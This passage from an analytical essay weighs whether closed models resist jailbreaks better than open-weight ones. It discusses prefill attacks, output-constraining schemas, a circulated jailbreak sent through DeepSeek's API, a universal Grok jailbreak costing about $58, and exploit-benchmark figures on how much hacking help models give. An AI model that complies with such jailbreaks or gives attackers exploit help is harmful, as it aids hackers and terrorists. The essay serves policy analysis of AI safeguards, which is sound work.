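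Most closed models would therefore probably do about as badly as open-weight ones if attackers fully controlled how the answer is generated, but the evidence on the models now in use is indirect. If closed models would do as badly, then nearly the whole gap in the second equation comes from access. In the first equation, some of it would still come from training and filters wherever an open-weight model is easier to jailbreak with a prompt. Both descriptions would be correct, because the closed model's better training would help only against people who can't control the output.

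### Does restricted access count as robustness?

Some would say that testing a closed model under full control misses the point, because no attacker has that control. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's own interface. By that definition, the interface is part of what is being tested. Someone who wants to know how likely a given service is to help a terrorist next week needs $r(\text{closed}, \text{API})$, and the rate under full control is irrelevant.

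Companies also restrict access on purpose. When a developer asked for prefilling on OpenAI's forum, an engineer answered "Unfortunately, we have no plans to allow pre-fill", and added that they wished it were possible, according to Do. A company that gives up a useful feature for safety gains some protection, and a comparison with open models should reasonably include it.

The operator of a hosted model can also block a new jailbreak the day after someone publishes it. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, a developer has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the weights are released. For open-weight models, $r$ can only rise, because attackers keep finding new methods and copies of the old weights stay in circulation.

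But these powers protect a model only if its operator uses them. The jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had circulated on social media since the previous version of the model, and Struppek and colleagues sent it through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have filtered it. Grok 4.5 is also closed, and finding a universal jailbreak for it cost about $58.

The protection is also easy to lose. Claude models accepted prefills until February 2026, and schemas with fixed fields unintentionally gave users of GPT-4o and Gemini nearly the same control over the output. Each time a company adds a feature that constrains the output, the rate for its service moves towards $r(\text{closed}, \text{full})$. If someone steals the weights or the company publishes them, the rate reaches that value. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, or a government deciding how well a company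 must guard them, needs an estimate of this value, which people who make the bank-vault argument dismiss.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, disagrees that restricted access is good. He told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful "will lock in power structure forever". His objection is about who should have control, not about whether refusals are harder to remove from a closed model. Someone who shares his view would see the access gap as a measure of how much freedom users of closed models lack.

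Attackers can choose their model, so they care about how much useful help each one gives. The Toolkit's product of compliance and ability is a better guide to this than the compliance rate alone. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in exploiting real flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76.2% without their system-level safeguards and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, according to The Decoder. If Kimi K3 never refuses, a closed model gives a would-be hacker more help only if it complies with more than about 42% of requests, because $0.42 \times 76.2 \approx 32.2$. In the simulated attack on a company network, where Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and the American models 28.5, the threshold is about 60%. These thresholds are rough because an attack needs many answers in a row and the hardest tasks may be all or nothing. In the Chrome test, for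 instance, the American models gained full control of the target system in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did and so could not give an attacker that level of help even if it complied with every request.
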